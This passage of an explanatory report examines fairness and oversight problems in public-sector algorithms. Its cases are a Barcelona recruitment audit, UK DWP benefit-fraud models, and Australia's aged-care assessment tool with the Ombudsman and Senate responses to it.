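Education may be another part of the explanation. Candidates in most of the higher education categories reached shortlists about 40% less often than people who had only finished secondary school, perhaps because many vacancies were for junior positions. Women made up about 60% of candidates with degrees or higher training, but 37% of those with a secondary certificate. A preference for less educated candidates would therefore put women at a disadvantage even if every analyst ignored candidates' sex.

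Some of the most striking results rest on little data. Candidates recorded as non-binary or "other" reached a shortlist in 10 of 285 cases (3.51%). At the men's rate of 11.89%, about 34 would have reached one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The audit also notes that the agency forwarded none of them to an employer, but forwarding was very rare for everyone. Even at the 0.518% rate for Spanish candidates, the agency would forward no one from a group of 285 about 23% of the time.

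The figures for candidates from outside the EU are harder to interpret. The audit gives their forwarding rate as 0.077% and the size of the group as 242, but one person in a group of 242 is 0.41%, so the two figures must count different things. Galdón-Clavell treats the results on non-binary candidates and national origin as indications, not firm findings. Her significance tests assume that the records are independent, but one person can appear in many of them, so the results look more certain than they are.

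The audit found no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. A search filter, a registration rule or a cut-off in the data seems a more likely cause than many separate decisions by analysts, which would be unlikely to exclude everyone above a certain age. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by age and sex, but nobody recorded when they did so. A log of the filters might have shown whether one of them excluded these candidates.

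The gap between the shares of men and women who reached a shortlist fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall share who reached one also fell, from about 18% to about 9%, and Galdón-Clavell says that she can't tell whether the service became fairer. The lower overall share alone should have reduced the gap only to a little over 3 points, so women's chances improved relative to men's. The reason could be a change in the vacancies or the candidates rather than in anyone's conduct.

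She concludes that no one can separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts using the available data. The agency could not have done so either, because the supplier did not disclose the platform's matching method or any fairness tests. A woman who asked why she had not been shortlisted could learn how women in general had fared, but nothing about her own case. The audit recommends that agencies record search terms and human decisions, obtain access to suppliers' test results when they buy software, and monitor results continuously. Continuous monitoring would create work for auditing firms like Eticas, where Galdón-Clavell works, but the change between 2017 and 2022 is a good reason to do it.

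### Benefit reviews in the United Kingdom

The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people on low incomes. An advance is a loan to cover the weeks before the first payment. In February 2024, the department compared the model's results for different groups and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request.

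The department had redacted the details of which age groups or nationalities the model selected too often and how large the differences were. The analysis did not cover race, sex or religion. The department considered the model reasonable and proportionate, partly because a member of staff makes the final decision on each payment. That person can prevent a wrongful refusal, but only reviews the case after the model has selected it. Someone whose advance is delayed by a check has less money for food that week, even if the payment is approved.

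Another DWP system, for housing benefit, shows why the department's confidence needs testing. In a pilot, more than 60% of the claims that the system rated as high-risk contained errors. Once the system was in general use, the share was little more than a third, according to figures later obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. A test before launch had also been a poor guide to later results in Amsterdam.

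In 2026, the department confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to select Universal Credit claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that some of the model's criteria will remain confidential "to protect the integrity of the benefit system". The department says that staff will still decide every case and that the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. Sarah Healey, its most senior official, said the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly.

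Keeping some criteria secret is reasonable. If claimants knew that a certain pattern of bank transfers led to a review, dishonest ones could avoid that pattern. The argument is much weaker for characteristics people can't easily change, such as age or disability. It also doesn't justify withholding the criteria from an independent auditor, who could test the model in confidence and publish only the differences between groups.

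The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, told IBTimes UK that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. It also said that only 21% of reviews find a payment error.

That figure describes the review programme, not the new model. The model might reduce the number of needless reviews. If it raised the share of reviewed claims with errors to 40%, staff would need an average of 2.5 reviews to find each error. To test whether the model reduces needless reviews, the department would have to review some claims chosen at random alongside those chosen by the model, and publish both results. It would also have to compare groups again. A claimant who receives a review letter would still not know why the model had selected her claim.

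### An aged-care tool that assessors could not correct

Australia's aged-care system uses software to decide how much help an older person can get at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns the person one of eight funding levels, and another decides how urgently they need support. The government made the tool mandatory in November 2025 and removed assessors' power to change its results. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so it resembles Robodebt more than Rotterdam's model.

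The Australian government wanted consistent aged care decisions for many thousands of people. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* explains that the best way to build a tool for this is to assess many people, record what care they needed, and check whether that care produced good results. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support different assessment answers should lead to.

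The tool also combines 11 separate assessments, each of which can be wrong. If each were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people. Many of those errors would not change a person's funding level, but an error of one level could change their funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year.

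People began to complain soon after the launch. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the tool gave a lower level of support to some people who had asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time of a Senate inquiry. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

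These numbers are good evidence of a problem, but they don't show its size reliably. Some people who asked for a review may have received the right result, while others never appealed because they did not know how the tool had scored them.

Aged Care Minister Sam Rae told Parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", but HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) reports that assessors disagreed. The statement was accurate in a narrow sense, because assessors supply the answers, but assessors could not change the result even if they thought it was clearly wrong. An assessor might therefore be tempted to adjust the answers until the tool produced the level she thought was right. The stored record would then describe a person who was more ill than the one she met, and an auditor who replayed the decision would find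 nothing wrong.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began an investigation in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted that the investigation then concerned complaints about the tool, not the algorithm itself. He published his report on 26 October and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that the department had set up legal rules without fully understanding them, and perhaps still did not understand them.

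The Ombudsman could reach these conclusions from the law, the complaints and the department's own files. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The department replied that it had tested the questions on 22,000 people in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 later assessments to improve the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

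One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* reports that the system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. Her family could see that the result looked wrong but could not tell which answers had led to it. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". It follows fixed rules, but it was opaque because the department had not explained them properly. He found that this went against the Robodebt royal commission's recommendation that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms.

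The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, shortly before the report came out. The Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce a person's result. If they can, a family with a copy of the assessor's answers should be able to find out exactly why the tool assigned a certain level. To learn whether that level provides enough care, somebody would have to follow what happens to people after their assessments.

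The Ombudsman and the Senate both want the law to let people overrule the tool, but in different circumstances. The Ombudsman recommended that officials be able to replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. In mid-2026, against the government's wishes, the Senate passed a bill that would let qualified assessors replace a result if they believe the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. The bill, as quoted by iTnews, requires such tools to "support, not replace" professional judgement. It would apparently give assessors no new power to lower a result they think is too high.

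The government has offered less. The Australian Greens, who co-sponsored the bill, say in *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* that the changes the government announced on the day of the vote covered only "outlier" cases. In October, the government promised a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

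The bill still needed lower house approval when iTnews reported on it. In late November 2026, a Senate committee was still asking for the same change. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that the committee, in its interim report, called on the government to amend the law immediately so that clinicians could overrule the results at the point of assessment.
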